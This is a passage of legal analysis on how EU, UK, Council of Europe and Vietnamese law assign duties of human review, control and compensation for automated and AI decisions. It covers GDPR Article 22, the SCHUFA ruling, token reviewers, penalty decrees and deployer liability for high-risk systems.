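If no company is bound, the duty may still rest with the state. *Neuroderechos y dogmática constitucional* (Pino Pino, 2024) treats Chile's whole paragraph as a set of instructions and limits for the legislature. On this reading, the words "at the service of people" restrict the laws that Congress may pass and restate more narrowly Article 1's rule that the state serves the human person. Congress could therefore breach the sentence, but Emotiv could not. This fits the command that "the law" shall regulate, but is hard to reconcile with Article 6, which binds private parties to the whole Constitution.

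A state can breach its duty to protect people even when a private person caused the harm. *X and Y v. the Netherlands* (1985) concerned a 16-year-old girl with a mental disability. A man assaulted her in a private care home, and Dutch law offered no effective way to prosecute him because she could not file the complaint herself. The European Court of Human Rights held that the Netherlands had violated her right to respect for private life by leaving this gap in its criminal law. A claimant could try the same argument if a state let companies run dangerous AI systems that nobody could stop. The claimant would have to show a serious effect on a protected right, and governments have wide discretion over how to protect people from one another.

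The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation that court belongs to, has since written a treaty that puts the duty on states from the start. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires each party to take measures so that activities involving AI systems respect human dignity and individual autonomy, and adequate oversight requirements are in place. Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη*, a Greek news report, explains that these measures must reflect how severe and how likely the risks are.

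Under Article 3, each party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to private actors who work on their behalf. For all other private actors, it must address the risks, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party states its choice in a declaration when it signs or ratifies, and may change that declaration at any time.

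A hospital that ranks patients on behalf of a public health service would fall under the first rule, while the online retailer would fall under the second. A state that applied all the principles to retailers would still have to decide in its own law whether the retailer or the software firm must be able to stop the agent. A state that chose other measures might conclude that existing consumer law was enough. In either case, the customer would have few legal grounds against the retailer until national law named a responsible party.

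The convention has more signatures than ratifications. dnoticias.pt's *Parlamento Europeu aprova assinatura de acordo sobre inteligência artificial* reports that the European Parliament approved it in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU ratified it on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). When Albania signed a month later, the Council of Europe (2026) put the number of signatories at 21. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists Canada, Japan and Iceland among those that have signed but not ratified, and gives no date of entry into force for the EU.

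The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. After that, each party must report to the others within two years of joining on what it has done about public and private actors. The convention creates no court, so a customer who thinks her government chose too weak a measure for retailers would have to bring her case under national law or the European Convention on Human Rights.

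## How data protection law finds the party that must provide human review

Data protection law binds private companies as well as public bodies. Unlike Viet Nam's AI law, Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people a right to have a person review certain decisions that a machine has made about them. The article's first paragraph does not say who must act. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on the "data subject", the person whom the data describe.

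### From the right to the controller

Later paragraphs of Article 22 name the *controller*, which in data protection law is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Article 22(2) allows solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. For decisions based on contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires the controller to let the person obtain human intervention "on the part of the controller", give their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

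Which party is the controller depends on the facts, whatever a contract calls the parties. A hospital that uses software to rank emergency patients is the controller because it decides why and how their data is used. A software firm that only runs the tool on the hospital's instructions is a *processor*, and Article 22 does not require it to supply a reviewer. Two organisations that make these decisions together are joint controllers and must agree on who does what.

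Data protection law places the duty to provide human review on whoever fits the description of a controller. This resembles Jonker's answer about the Scottish executor, except that a court can identify the controller without waiting for anyone to be appointed. Article 4(2) of the Vietnamese law has no comparable description.

Article 22(3) applies only when the controller can rely on contract or consent. A company with no exception might argue that Article 22(1) merely gives people a right to object, so it can automate every refusal until somebody complains. An applicant who does not know that a computer refused her would never complain. European data protection authorities rejected this reading in guidelines they finalised in 2018. The Court of Justice of the EU (2023) also rejected it in *OQ v Land Hessen*, holding that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, which a controller can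 infringe even if no individual invokes it.

A prohibition binds anyone who could do what it forbids, so the controller has a duty even when no exception applies. It can involve a person in the decision before it takes effect, automate the decision under one of the exceptions and offer the required safeguards, or not make the decision. In each case, it owes the duty to the individual, who can complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

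### SCHUFA: one company calculates, another refuses

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA judgment, after a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to banks and other customers. A lender refused a loan to a woman the Court calls OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

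OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be a decision under Article 22. The Court went through three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but recital 71 says that a decision may include "a measure". The Court read the concept broadly enough to cover a calculated probability of repayment.
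2. The decision must be based solely on automated processing. Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was *profiling*, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, and the question from Wiesbaden already described it as automated. At this step the Court did not consider what a bank employee might do with the score.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank that receives an insufficient score refuses the loan in almost all cases, so the score affected the applicant at least significantly.

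The Court concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the customer "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. In its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU describes this as a "determining role". The Court did not set a percentage for how much the customer must rely on the score.

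The Court's main practical reason was to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision and the score were treated as preparation, SCHUFA would escape Article 22, and OQ could not require it to explain the logic of the score. The bank might owe her that explanation but would generally be unable to give it, because it lacked the information. In effect, the Court extended the duty to the party that could perform it, which is O'Neill's condition for taking a right seriously.

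The bank may share the obligation. Ruth Boardman, a data protection lawyer, notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that it falls on the credit agency "rather than just on the lender".

The Court did not find that SCHUFA had broken the law, but left the Wiesbaden court to check whether Germany's data protection statute validly authorised the scoring. The Wiesbaden court doubted that it did, because the statute regulates the use of scores and not their production. If the authorisation was invalid, SCHUFA would automatically be in breach of the prohibition.

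The reasoning is weakest in depending so much on how banks behave. As an analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the Court needed the German court's factual finding to show that the score was a decision. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* likewise observes that a score's effect depends mainly on how much lenders rely on it. An agency can therefore acquire the duty because of what its customers do.

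The Court returned to credit scoring in February 2025. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a blog post on the case, describes how an Austrian mobile operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. The explanation matters for human review because an applicant who cannot tell which data counted against her has little to say to a reviewer.

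### How much weight the loan officer gives the score

Suppose an agency scores loan applicants from 0 to 100, and a bank's software recommends refusing anyone below 40. Whether Article 22 applies to the agency, the bank or both depends on what the bank's loan officer does.

| Loan officer's practice | Refusals | Is the agency's score a decision? | Is the bank's refusal solely automated? |
|---|---|---|---|
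| No officer; the software refuses | 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Signs whatever the software proposes | 1,000 | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Studies every file and usually agrees | 950 | Unclear | No |
| Treats the score as one factor of several | 550 | Probably not | No |

If nobody at the bank looks at the applications, both companies need an exception under Article 22(2) and must provide human intervention. An applicant with a wrong score may need both reviewers, because only the agency's could correct the score and only the bank's could grant the loan.

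Adding an officer who signs everything does almost nothing to take a decision outside Article 22. The Dutch government also reads SCHUFA this way. According to a document of the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, Article 22 can apply when the outcome depends mainly on an automatically generated probability, even if a human makes the final decision.

The case of the officer who studies every file is harder to decide. Her refusal rate is nearly as high as that of the officer who only signs, and the Court relied on a refusal rate when it found that the score mattered. But people with low scores may also have weak finances, in which case she would have refused most of them without the score. It would help to look at applicants with a low score and an otherwise sound file. If she lends to most of them, it is hard to say that the score determines the result.

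The agency does the same thing in all four situations and may not know which one it is in. It could use its contract to ask banks how they use the scores, or to forbid them from refusing people on the score alone. But a bank would have some reason to overstate how independent its officers are. The risk of being wrong still falls largely on the agency, because Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that their processing is lawful.

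### Courts and regulators on token reviewers

Regulators have long refused to treat a signature as proof of human involvement. In 2019, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), summarised its own guidance and that of its European counterparts. Under that guidance, reviewers should not routinely apply the system's recommendation. They have to weigh and interpret it, and they need the authority and competence to go against it.

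The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola on 4 April 2023. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud, and argued that a specialist team had looked at the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court held that Uber had not shown that the team's role was more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the team's members had. The court also treated some of Ola's decisions as automated, including deductions from drivers' earnings. The drivers mainly wanted information, and the rulings entitled them to an explanation of the logic behind such decisions.

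The Italian bidder who suspected a public authority of using AI lost for lack of proof. The Uber ruling eases that problem. The drivers could not see what happened inside Uber, and the court expected the company to explain what its reviewers had done.

Italy's data protection authority has twice fined Foodinho, a food delivery company in the Glovo group. Foodinho's software scored its riders, and those with high scores could choose their shifts first. In 2021 the authority fined the company €2.6 million, partly for not giving riders a way to obtain human intervention or contest these decisions. In November 2024 it fined the company another €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders, including in automated decisions to block or deactivate accounts. Both fines covered several breaches, so we can't tell from them how large a fine for lacking human review alone would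 be. In both cases the authority pursued the company that used the scores to manage its riders.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has written the most practical advice on organising real human involvement. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) dates the final guidance to 23 July 2025. Under the guidance, assessors should consider relevant factors that the algorithm did not use, understand AI well enough to judge the output, and work with a screen whose design does not push them towards agreement. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a government notice, describes the document as largely examples and questions about people, technology, design, process and governance. The AP's press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025),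 warns about time pressure and unclear systems, which a manager can create without changing anyone's formal authority.

In October 2024, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP, 2024) also accepted that public bodies may use software to choose whom to investigate without a specific law, if a person then meaningfully assesses whether there should be consequences. The government added, in answers published by the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2025), that the selection may only prompt steps such as asking questions or gathering information. The public body must also check for discrimination beforehand and keep checking for it. The AP later urged the tax authority to produce a plan by 1 December 2025 for testing its automated selection tools against these requirements.

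### The UK's statutory test

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The new Article 22C explicitly requires the controller to tell people about significant automated decisions and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

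The duty has also become weaker because UK controllers no longer need a contract, consent or a specific law to make most automated decisions. A prohibition remains mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data, or that rely on one particular legal basis for processing. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026) quotes the ICO describing the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". A British lender can therefore automate its refusals as long as a person is available to review them afterwards, and applicants who don't ask for a review may not get one.

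Parliament did not define "meaningful", though ministers may specify by regulation which cases count. The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, sets out what the person should be able to do:

- review the decision early enough to affect the outcome
- change it, with real discretion and authority to do so
- understand the system's logic, limits and risks
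- take account of the relevant data and factors.

This has to happen for every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough, and the organisation should record what the person did. Designing the system does not count either, because it happens before there is an individual case to influence. Here the ICO is stricter than the Consiglio di Stato was in its first ruling on the Italian teachers, which let officials exercise their discretion when writing the rule. The ICO consulted on the draft until 29 May 2026. Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* (2026) describes separate regulations that now oblige the ICO to prepare a code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

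A different test applies to the intelligence services. Their decisions count as "entirely" automated only if the process gives no human an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence them. An officer who could reject proposals but never reads them would count as enough human involvement under this test, but not under the general one.

Employers seem to have trouble with the general test. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on recruitment, found that most of the employers the regulator engaged with believed their tools only supported decisions, while the evidence suggested that the tools were making them. In the ICO's example, a system labels candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review everyone, but he concentrates on the green candidates and barely glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The red candidates have received a solely automated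 decision, even though a human clicked the button, while a green candidate in the same round may have had a proper review.

The ICO lets employers either involve a person meaningfully for every candidate or accept that they are automating decisions and provide the required safeguards. It also expects the developers of these tools to review their design and marketing. But Article 22C binds developers only if they are controllers themselves, so the enforceable duty stays with the employer.

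### Whether EU reform has changed Article 22

The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025, as part of the simplification drive that also produced the AI Act Omnibus. The new text would have listed the situations in which controllers may automate decisions, and made clear that they may do so even where a human could decide. This would have helped businesses that rely on automation by weakening the argument that automation is not "necessary" for a contract if an employee could do the job. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

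Member states seem to have agreed with the critics. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the first compromise dropped the change to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) is dated 20 February, and the Council was discussing a second compromise text in April. The Omnibus that took effect in July 2026 amended the AI Act but did not change Article 22, so the wording that the Court interpreted in SCHUFA appears to remain the law in October 2026.

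### Decisions about people, and systems that keep acting

Article 22 helps the emergency patient whose hospital uses a tool to rank patients. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) uses almost the same example and treats algorithmic triage as automated decision-making if no human is meaningfully involved. The hospital is the controller, so it must provide the human reviewer. Because the tool uses health data, the hospital also needs a much stronger justification for leaving the nurse out of the decision. A review the next day would be useless to a patient who needed treatment at once, so in practice the nurse has to be able to change the tool's ranking before anyone waits because of it.

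Many other systems never make a decision of this kind. The GDPR applies only to personal data, and Article 22 only to decisions about individuals. A self-driving vehicle that brakes too late can kill someone, but it has not evaluated that person or refused them anything. Most systems on Viet Nam's high-risk list are in transport, and a right modelled on Article 22 would probably not cover most of those. The requirement of a significant effect excludes other systems. In the ICO's draft, a video service's film recommendations are typically outside the rules because they seldom affect anyone's rights or opportunities.

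Whether the online retailer must provide human review may depend on why its agent cancels an order. Cancelling a paid order affects a customer's rights under a contract, and the European authorities' 2018 guidelines give the cancellation of a contract as an example of a legal effect. If the agent cancels because the customer looks like a fraudster, it has profiled her, and she has a good argument that the retailer must provide a human reviewer. If it cancels because it misread a stock file, the cancellation would probably not count as a decision about her under the ICO's draft, which requires some evaluation of personal information and excludes the mere application of a rule that a human has set. The EU text is less clear, because it covers all automated processing, "including" profiling.

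Even if all 3,000 customers could claim a review, the retailer could comply by having an employee look at each complaint the next day, and the agent could keep cancelling orders in the meantime. Article 22 entitles each customer to a review by a person who can reverse her cancellation, but it does not require the retailer to have someone on duty who can pause the agent. It requires nothing of the company that built the model unless that company is also a controller.

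## When breach of a general principle can be punished

A regulator that learns of the retailer's 3,000 cancelled orders could require the retailer to give night staff a way to pause the agent. It could also fine the retailer because nobody could pause the agent that night. The requirement applies only to future conduct, so the retailer needs no earlier warning. The fine punishes past conduct, so it is fair only if the retailer could have known at the time that the law required it to act.

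Under the principle of legality, authorities may punish conduct only if the law already made it an offence, in terms clear enough for people to foresee what the offence covers and who can commit it. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects this principle for criminal offences, and the European Court of Human Rights decides for itself what counts as criminal. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), a case on fair trial rights, the Court treated a fine of 60 marks after a traffic collision as criminal, although German law did not. Viet Nam applies a version of the principle to administrative penalties. Article 3 of its 2012 Law on Handling of Administrative Violations allows authorities to penalise only acts that the law defines as violations.

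### Whether anyone could foresee a fine under Article 4(2)

"Selling an AI agent that has no pause function" would work as an offence, because it specifies an omission and only a seller can commit it. Article 4(2) of the Vietnamese law describes a state of affairs without saying who must bring it about, so the retailer and the software firm could each have left human control to the other, and neither could have known that it would be the one fined. If the ministry could fine either, officials would in effect decide after the event who had committed the offence.

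The requirements of Article 4(2) are also unclear. The Minister of Science and Technology described people supervising AI in crucial decisions when he presented the bill on 21 November 2025, according to CafeF's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực trí tuệ nhân tạo*. The text the National Assembly passed 19 days later covers every decision and action.

The usual reply is that no legislature can describe every offence in detail, and that people can learn what a general rule means from other sources. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager argued that the legal definition of a medicine was too vague to convict him of selling products such as vitamin C without being a pharmacist. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed, holding that a law can be foreseeable even if people need legal advice to understand it. The court said this is especially true for professionals, who can be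 expected to take special care in assessing the risks of their work.

Earlier warnings can have the same effect. Hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham's computers three times in 2008 and 2009, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the company under a statute that bans "unfair" business practices. Wyndham objected that nobody had told it what level of security the statute required. In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected that defence, pointing to the FTC's published guidance, its complaints against other companies and the earlier break-ins at Wyndham itself. However, the court applied a less demanding standard of notice than it would have in a criminal case, and the FTC was not seeking a fine.

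Courts cannot always make a vague offence clear enough through interpretation. Estonian courts convicted a privatisation official partly because his conduct offended the general sense of justice. In *Liivik v. Estonia* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that the conviction violated Article 7 because he could not have foreseen it on such vague criteria.

The reply is convincing about what a general rule requires, but much less so about who must do it. French law reserved the sale of medicines to pharmacists, so the only doubt was whether vitamin C was a medicine. The hotel group was being sued over its own network. Neither court had to choose between several companies that might each have been responsible. The retailer and the software firm could both know from guidance that an agent needs a pause function, and each still expect the other to provide it. The argument from foreseeability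 therefore works best against a company that builds and runs its own agent and has already been warned.

Professional advice would not have helped much in Viet Nam at first. In February 2026, shortly before the AI law took effect, the law firm Baker McKenzie wrote in *Vietnam artificial intelligence law foundation and outlook* that the law contained "many discrepancies and vague issues" for the Government to clarify. A company advised that the law is unclear has taken the advice *Cantoni* requires, but still cannot foresee a fine.

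### How the EU makes general requirements punishable

Article 99 of the EU AI Act solves the problem by listing the duties whose breach can be punished. Under Article 99(4), authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or, for larger companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more. Most of the listed duties apply to particular roles, such as providers (Article 16) and deployers (Article 26). Article 14, on human oversight, is not on the list, so a software firm that sells a ranking tool without an override would be fined for breaching Article 16 instead.

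The list specifies who can commit the offence but leaves some doubt about what conduct counts as one. A hospital, for example, may not know how much training a nurse needs to have the "necessary" competence under Article 26. A public hospital may also face no fine, because Article 99(8) lets each member state decide how far its authorities can fine public bodies.

The GDPR allows fines for breach of the principles themselves. Under Article 5(1), personal data "shall be" processed lawfully, fairly and transparently, with no mention of who must ensure this. But Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for complying and for being able to demonstrate compliance. Article 83(5) then caps fines for breaches of the basic principles at €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same cap applies to breaches of individuals' rights, including the right to human intervention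 that Foodinho failed to respect.

Words such as "fairly" are still vague, a problem the Court of Justice of the EU partly addressed in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023). A Berlin regulator had fined a property company about €14 million, mainly for keeping tenants' data longer than necessary. The Court held that regulators can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement of the GDPR. A controller meets this test if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, even if it did not know which provision it was breaching. A company that made a reasonable mistake about an unclear principle therefore has some protection from fines.

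Viet Nam could copy Article 5(2) by adding a sentence that makes deployers answerable for Article 4(2), but this would suit AI less well than data protection. A data controller can usually comply by changing its own decisions about the data, whereas no single role in the Vietnamese AI law has that much influence over a system. A list of duties for each role, as in the EU AI Act, would probably be fairer.

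### What Viet Nam has made punishable so far

Article 29(1) of the Vietnamese law makes organisations and individuals that violate it liable to administrative penalties or prosecution, depending on how serious the violation is, but sets no amounts. Under Article 29(5), the Government is to detail the administrative penalties for violations "caused by artificial intelligence systems", in VGP's translation. That phrase names the system where one would expect the person or organisation responsible for the violation.

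The bill that the minister presented went further, setting maximum fines of VND 2 billion for organisations and VND 1 billion for individuals. CafeF's *Đề xuất phạt tới 2 tỉ đồng với hành vi dùng AI* adds that a breach of Article 11 of the bill could have cost an organisation up to 2% of its previous year's turnover in Viet Nam, or 2% of global turnover for a repeat offence. Because the turnover fines were tied to that article, a breach of a general principle would have come under the ordinary maximum at most. None of these figures is in the final law.

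The Government has since adopted a penalty decree that sounds relevant. Decree 401/2026, dated 4 November 2026, covers the digital technology industry. The maximum fine is VND 200 million for an organisation, about $7,800, and VND 100 million for an individual, as Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026) reports. Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026) gives 22 December 2026 as the date it takes effect. (The English report VietnamPlus' *Fines of up to 200 million VND for violations in digital technology* gives 22 November, which seems to be a mistake.)

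Báo Mới's *Vi phạm trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* describes the main offences. An organisation that deliberately obstructs lawful digital technology work, or helps others to do something prohibited, faces a fine of VND 90 to 140 million. Using digital products to commit prohibited acts carries a fine of VND 140 to 170 million if no specialised law already penalises it. The highest fines, VND 170 to 200 million, are for exploiting digital technology activities to harm national interests or other people's rights, health or lives. Authorities can also order a company to recall a product or hand over illegal profits.

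None of these offences consists of failing to keep an AI system under human control. A prosecutor might try to apply the highest band to the retailer, because the cancellations harmed customers' rights. But the Vietnamese verb "lợi dụng" means taking advantage of something, and the retailer did not take advantage of its agent's mistake. The decree also implements a different statute, the Law on Digital Technology Industry, and the AI law repealed that statute's chapter on AI. AI appears in the decree largely as an industry that receives state support. For example, a company that lies to get support for a large AI data centre can be fined VND 150 to 200 million.

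A second decree, 415/2026, may come closer to punishing a breach of the principle when a company is running an AI trial. It penalises violations in science, technology and technology transfer, and the headline of Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Quy định về xử phạt vi phạm quy định trong cơ chế* (2026) refers to controlled trials. Article 21 of the AI law applies the rules on science, technology and innovation to AI trials, so the decree could apply to a company that breaks the conditions of such a trial. If those conditions require a human supervisor, the company has a specific duty as well as a general principle to follow.

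As of 20 November 2026, the Government does not appear to have adopted a decree under Article 29(5) on penalties for breaches of the AI law in general. If it has not, breaching Article 4(2) is not a defined administrative offence, and breaching the more specific duties of human intervention in Article 14 probably isn't either. Article 14 at least specifies who must act, so a decree could make breaches of it offences with little extra drafting. The same is true of the ban on disabling safeguards in Article 7(4), which anyone can breach.

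The Government's data protection decree shows what such an AI decree might look like. Mondaq's *Vietnam Issues Cybersecurity And Personal Data Protection Sanctions Decree* explains that Decree 330/2026, in force since 19 August, sets different maximum fines for different failures. These include VND 70 million for breaking the consent rules, VND 80 million for breaching the duty to report data leaks and VND 30 million for failing to appoint a data protection officer properly. For some breaches of the rules on sending data abroad, the maximum is 5% of the previous year's revenue. Violations committed before 19 August still carry the penalties in force at the time, as the principle of legality requires.

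An AI decree might also need higher maximum fines than Decree 401. When that decree was a draft, the city of Hải Phòng warned that VND 200 million might not deter large technology groups, and Tây Ninh province proposed fines based on revenue. According to VnEconomy's *Cần rà soát lại mức phạt tối đa 200 triệu đồng*, the drafters replied that Article 24 of the Law on Handling of Administrative Violations fixes the maximum for the sector. In November 2026 the National Assembly was considering a revision of that law. SGGP's *NA to scrutinise laws on data security, e-identification and authentication* reports that the revision would raise the highest fine for organisations to VND 3 billion and specify a maximum for each sector. Higher fines would make a clear list of offences more important.

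### What a regulator can do without a defined offence

Regulators have tools other than fines, and most of them require a less exact duty than a fine does. The table lists these tools roughly in order of how exact the duty must be, from least to most.

| Tool | What the law must settle first | Provision in Viet Nam's AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | A general aim | Article 10(4) on risk classes; Article 12(3) on incidents |
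| Information request | Who holds the information and why the regulator needs it | Article 28(3), during inspections |
| Corrective order | What is wrong and who can put it right | Article 10(6), on wrong classifications and incomplete files |
| Suspension | What risk or incident justifies it | Articles 10(6), 12(3) and 35(2) |
| Fine | An offence defined before the conduct, and who can commit it | Article 29, through a decree |
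| Prosecution | A crime defined in the Penal Code, and personal or corporate guilt | Article 29(1), with the Penal Code |

Information requests are particularly useful when nobody knows who was responsible. Article 28(3) requires the organisations involved to hand over system logs, training data and technical files so that inspectors can establish the cause of an incident or allocate liability. Inspectors might learn from the logs that the agent had a pause function and that the retailer had restricted it to day managers. Under Article 31(2), the request must be necessary and proportionate.

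The tools are not ordered by how much they cost a company. Suspending an agent for a month could easily cost the retailer more than VND 200 million. The regulator can still base this more expensive measure on a less exact duty, because a suspension protects people from a present risk and does not depend on anyone's guilt. It also has to end when the risk does. If the ministry kept the agent suspended after the retailer had solved the problem, the suspension would begin to look like a punishment, and the retailer would have a strong reason to challenge it.

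Prosecution, at the other end of the table, is the least suitable way to enforce Article 4(2). Viet Nam's Penal Code allows punishment only for crimes it defines, and companies can commit only some of them. If a machine that could not be stopped caused a death, a court might convict someone of an existing crime, but it would be punishing that crime and not the breach of the principle.

### How an order creates the missing duty

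Suppose the ministry inspects the retailer in January 2027 and finds from the logs that no one on the night shift could pause the agent. Article 12(3) lets the ministry require the suspension of an AI system of any risk class after an incident. The ministry uses this power to order the retailer to suspend the agent at once and keep it off until every shift includes a named employee who can pause it within five minutes. The retailer must also send the ministry the results of a test.

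The order gives the retailer the specific duty that Article 4(2) lacked. The retailer owes this duty to the ministry, and an inspector with a stopwatch can check compliance. In Hohfeld's terms, the ministry has used its power to turn the retailer's liability into a duty. The retailer can always comply, because if the software firm refuses to add a pause function for night staff, the retailer can leave the agent off and have employees process the orders.

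The retailer might object that Article 12(3) lets the ministry suspend the agent but not dictate staffing. The ministry could reply that it has only stated when the reason for the suspension will end. That reading is reasonable, but a general power to order corrections would be a safer basis for the order. The order does not bind the software firm or other retailers that use the same agent, and it does not give customers a claim.

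In March the retailer restarts the agent with nobody on the night shift who can pause it. The retailer can no longer say it thought this was the software firm's job. Article 83(6) of the GDPR covers this situation by allowing a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for disobeying a regulator's order. Similarly, the FTC in the US generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of the ban on unfair and deceptive practices, but it can seek penalties once the company violates an order. Facebook accepted an FTC order on privacy in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it.

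An order has this effect only if it is more specific than the principle behind it. The FTC ordered LabMD, a medical laboratory, to set up a "reasonably designed" data security programme. In 2018 a federal appeals court held the order unenforceable because it did not tell LabMD to stop doing anything in particular, so a judge could not determine whether the company had obeyed. An order to "ensure human control" of the agent would have the same defect.

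In Viet Nam, the retailer would still not be fined for its disobedience in March under the offences described in Decree 401. The Government could change this through a decree under Article 29(5) that penalises anyone who disobeys an order about an AI system. Inspectors would then have to decide what human control requires in each case, but a company would know its duty before it could be fined for breaching it. But the 3,000 cancellations would go unpunished, as would the first incident at any other company that had not yet received an order.

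## How compensation is divided among developers, deployers and users

A company may have to compensate the people it harmed even if no regulator can fine it. Under Article 29(1) of Viet Nam's AI law, anyone who violates the law and causes damage must pay compensation under civil law. Under Article 29(2), if a high-risk system causes damage even though people managed, operated and used it in accordance with the regulations, the deployer must still compensate the injured person. Unlike Article 4(2), Article 29(2) specifies who must act and towards whom, and it applies without anyone having to decide who should have controlled the system.

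### A loss of one billion dong

Suppose a hospital uses a surgical robot from the high-risk list and follows every rule. During an operation, the robot makes a wrong cut that nobody can explain, and the patient's loss comes to VND 1 billion, about $39,000. As the deployer, the hospital owes her the whole sum, and she does not have to prove that anyone was careless. This helps her considerably because, as Nong points out, fault is especially hard to prove when nobody can explain a system's reasoning.

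After paying compensation, the hospital may want *recourse*, the right to recover some or all of that money from another responsible party. In the Vietnamese text, which LuatVietnam (2025) reproduces, the deployer can ask the provider, the developer or others for reimbursement "nếu có thỏa thuận giữa các bên" (if there is an agreement between the parties). Viet Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence* translates the condition the same way. VGP translates it as "subject to any agreement between the parties", which suggests that the hospital could recover by default and a contract could only change the terms. The Vietnamese text prevails, so a hospital without a reimbursement clause has no recourse under this paragraph.

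| Provider and contract | Patient receives | Hospital's final cost | Provider's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent, full reimbursement clause | VND 1 billion | 0 | VND 1 billion |
| Solvent, clause capped at VND 300 million | VND 1 billion | VND 700 million | VND 300 million |
| Solvent, no clause | VND 1 billion | VND 1 billion | 0 |
| Cannot be reached, full clause | VND 1 billion | VND 1 billion | 0 |

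The table omits the developer of the robot's underlying model because hospitals seldom have a contract with it. Article 29(2) mentions the developer as a possible source of reimbursement, but only if there is an agreement, so hospitals usually won't be able to claim from it.

The law does little to prevent the situation in the last row. A foreign provider of a high-risk system must have a legal contact point in Viet Nam, but it needs a commercial presence or an authorised representative only if the system requires certification before use. A contact point can receive a claim but may have no money to pay it. Article 14(5) encourages providers and deployers to take out liability insurance but does not require it. Nong suggests that future rules could use compulsory insurance or compensation funds. Either would also help if the hospital could not pay, since Article 29(2) gives the patient no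 claim against anyone else.

Conventus Law, a legal publisher, compares this rule to product liability because the party closest to the harm pays first. The comparison is only partly right, because product liability normally makes the manufacturer pay, while this rule makes the buyer pay. The rule helps the patient, who knows which hospital operated on her but may never have heard of the provider. It is hard on the hospital, which pays for a fault it could neither find nor repair. It also gives the provider little financial reason to repair the fault unless the contract creates one.

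The result should be different if the provider broke the law, for example by selling a robot without the means of intervention that Article 14 requires. The patient could then claim against the provider under Article 29(1). The hospital probably could too, because the requirement of an agreement belongs to the paragraph on properly run systems, and there is little reason to let it protect a provider that broke the law.

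### Exemptions and intruders

Article 29(3) releases the deployer in two situations, one of which is damage that results *entirely* from the injured person's *intentional* fault. A hospital therefore cannot use this exemption against a patient who carelessly forgets to mention a metal implant. Even a patient who hides the implant on purpose may keep her claim if the robot should have detected it. Viet Nam's Civil Code separately denies people compensation for the part of a loss that their own fault caused, but it is unclear whether this rule reduces a claim under Article 29(2).

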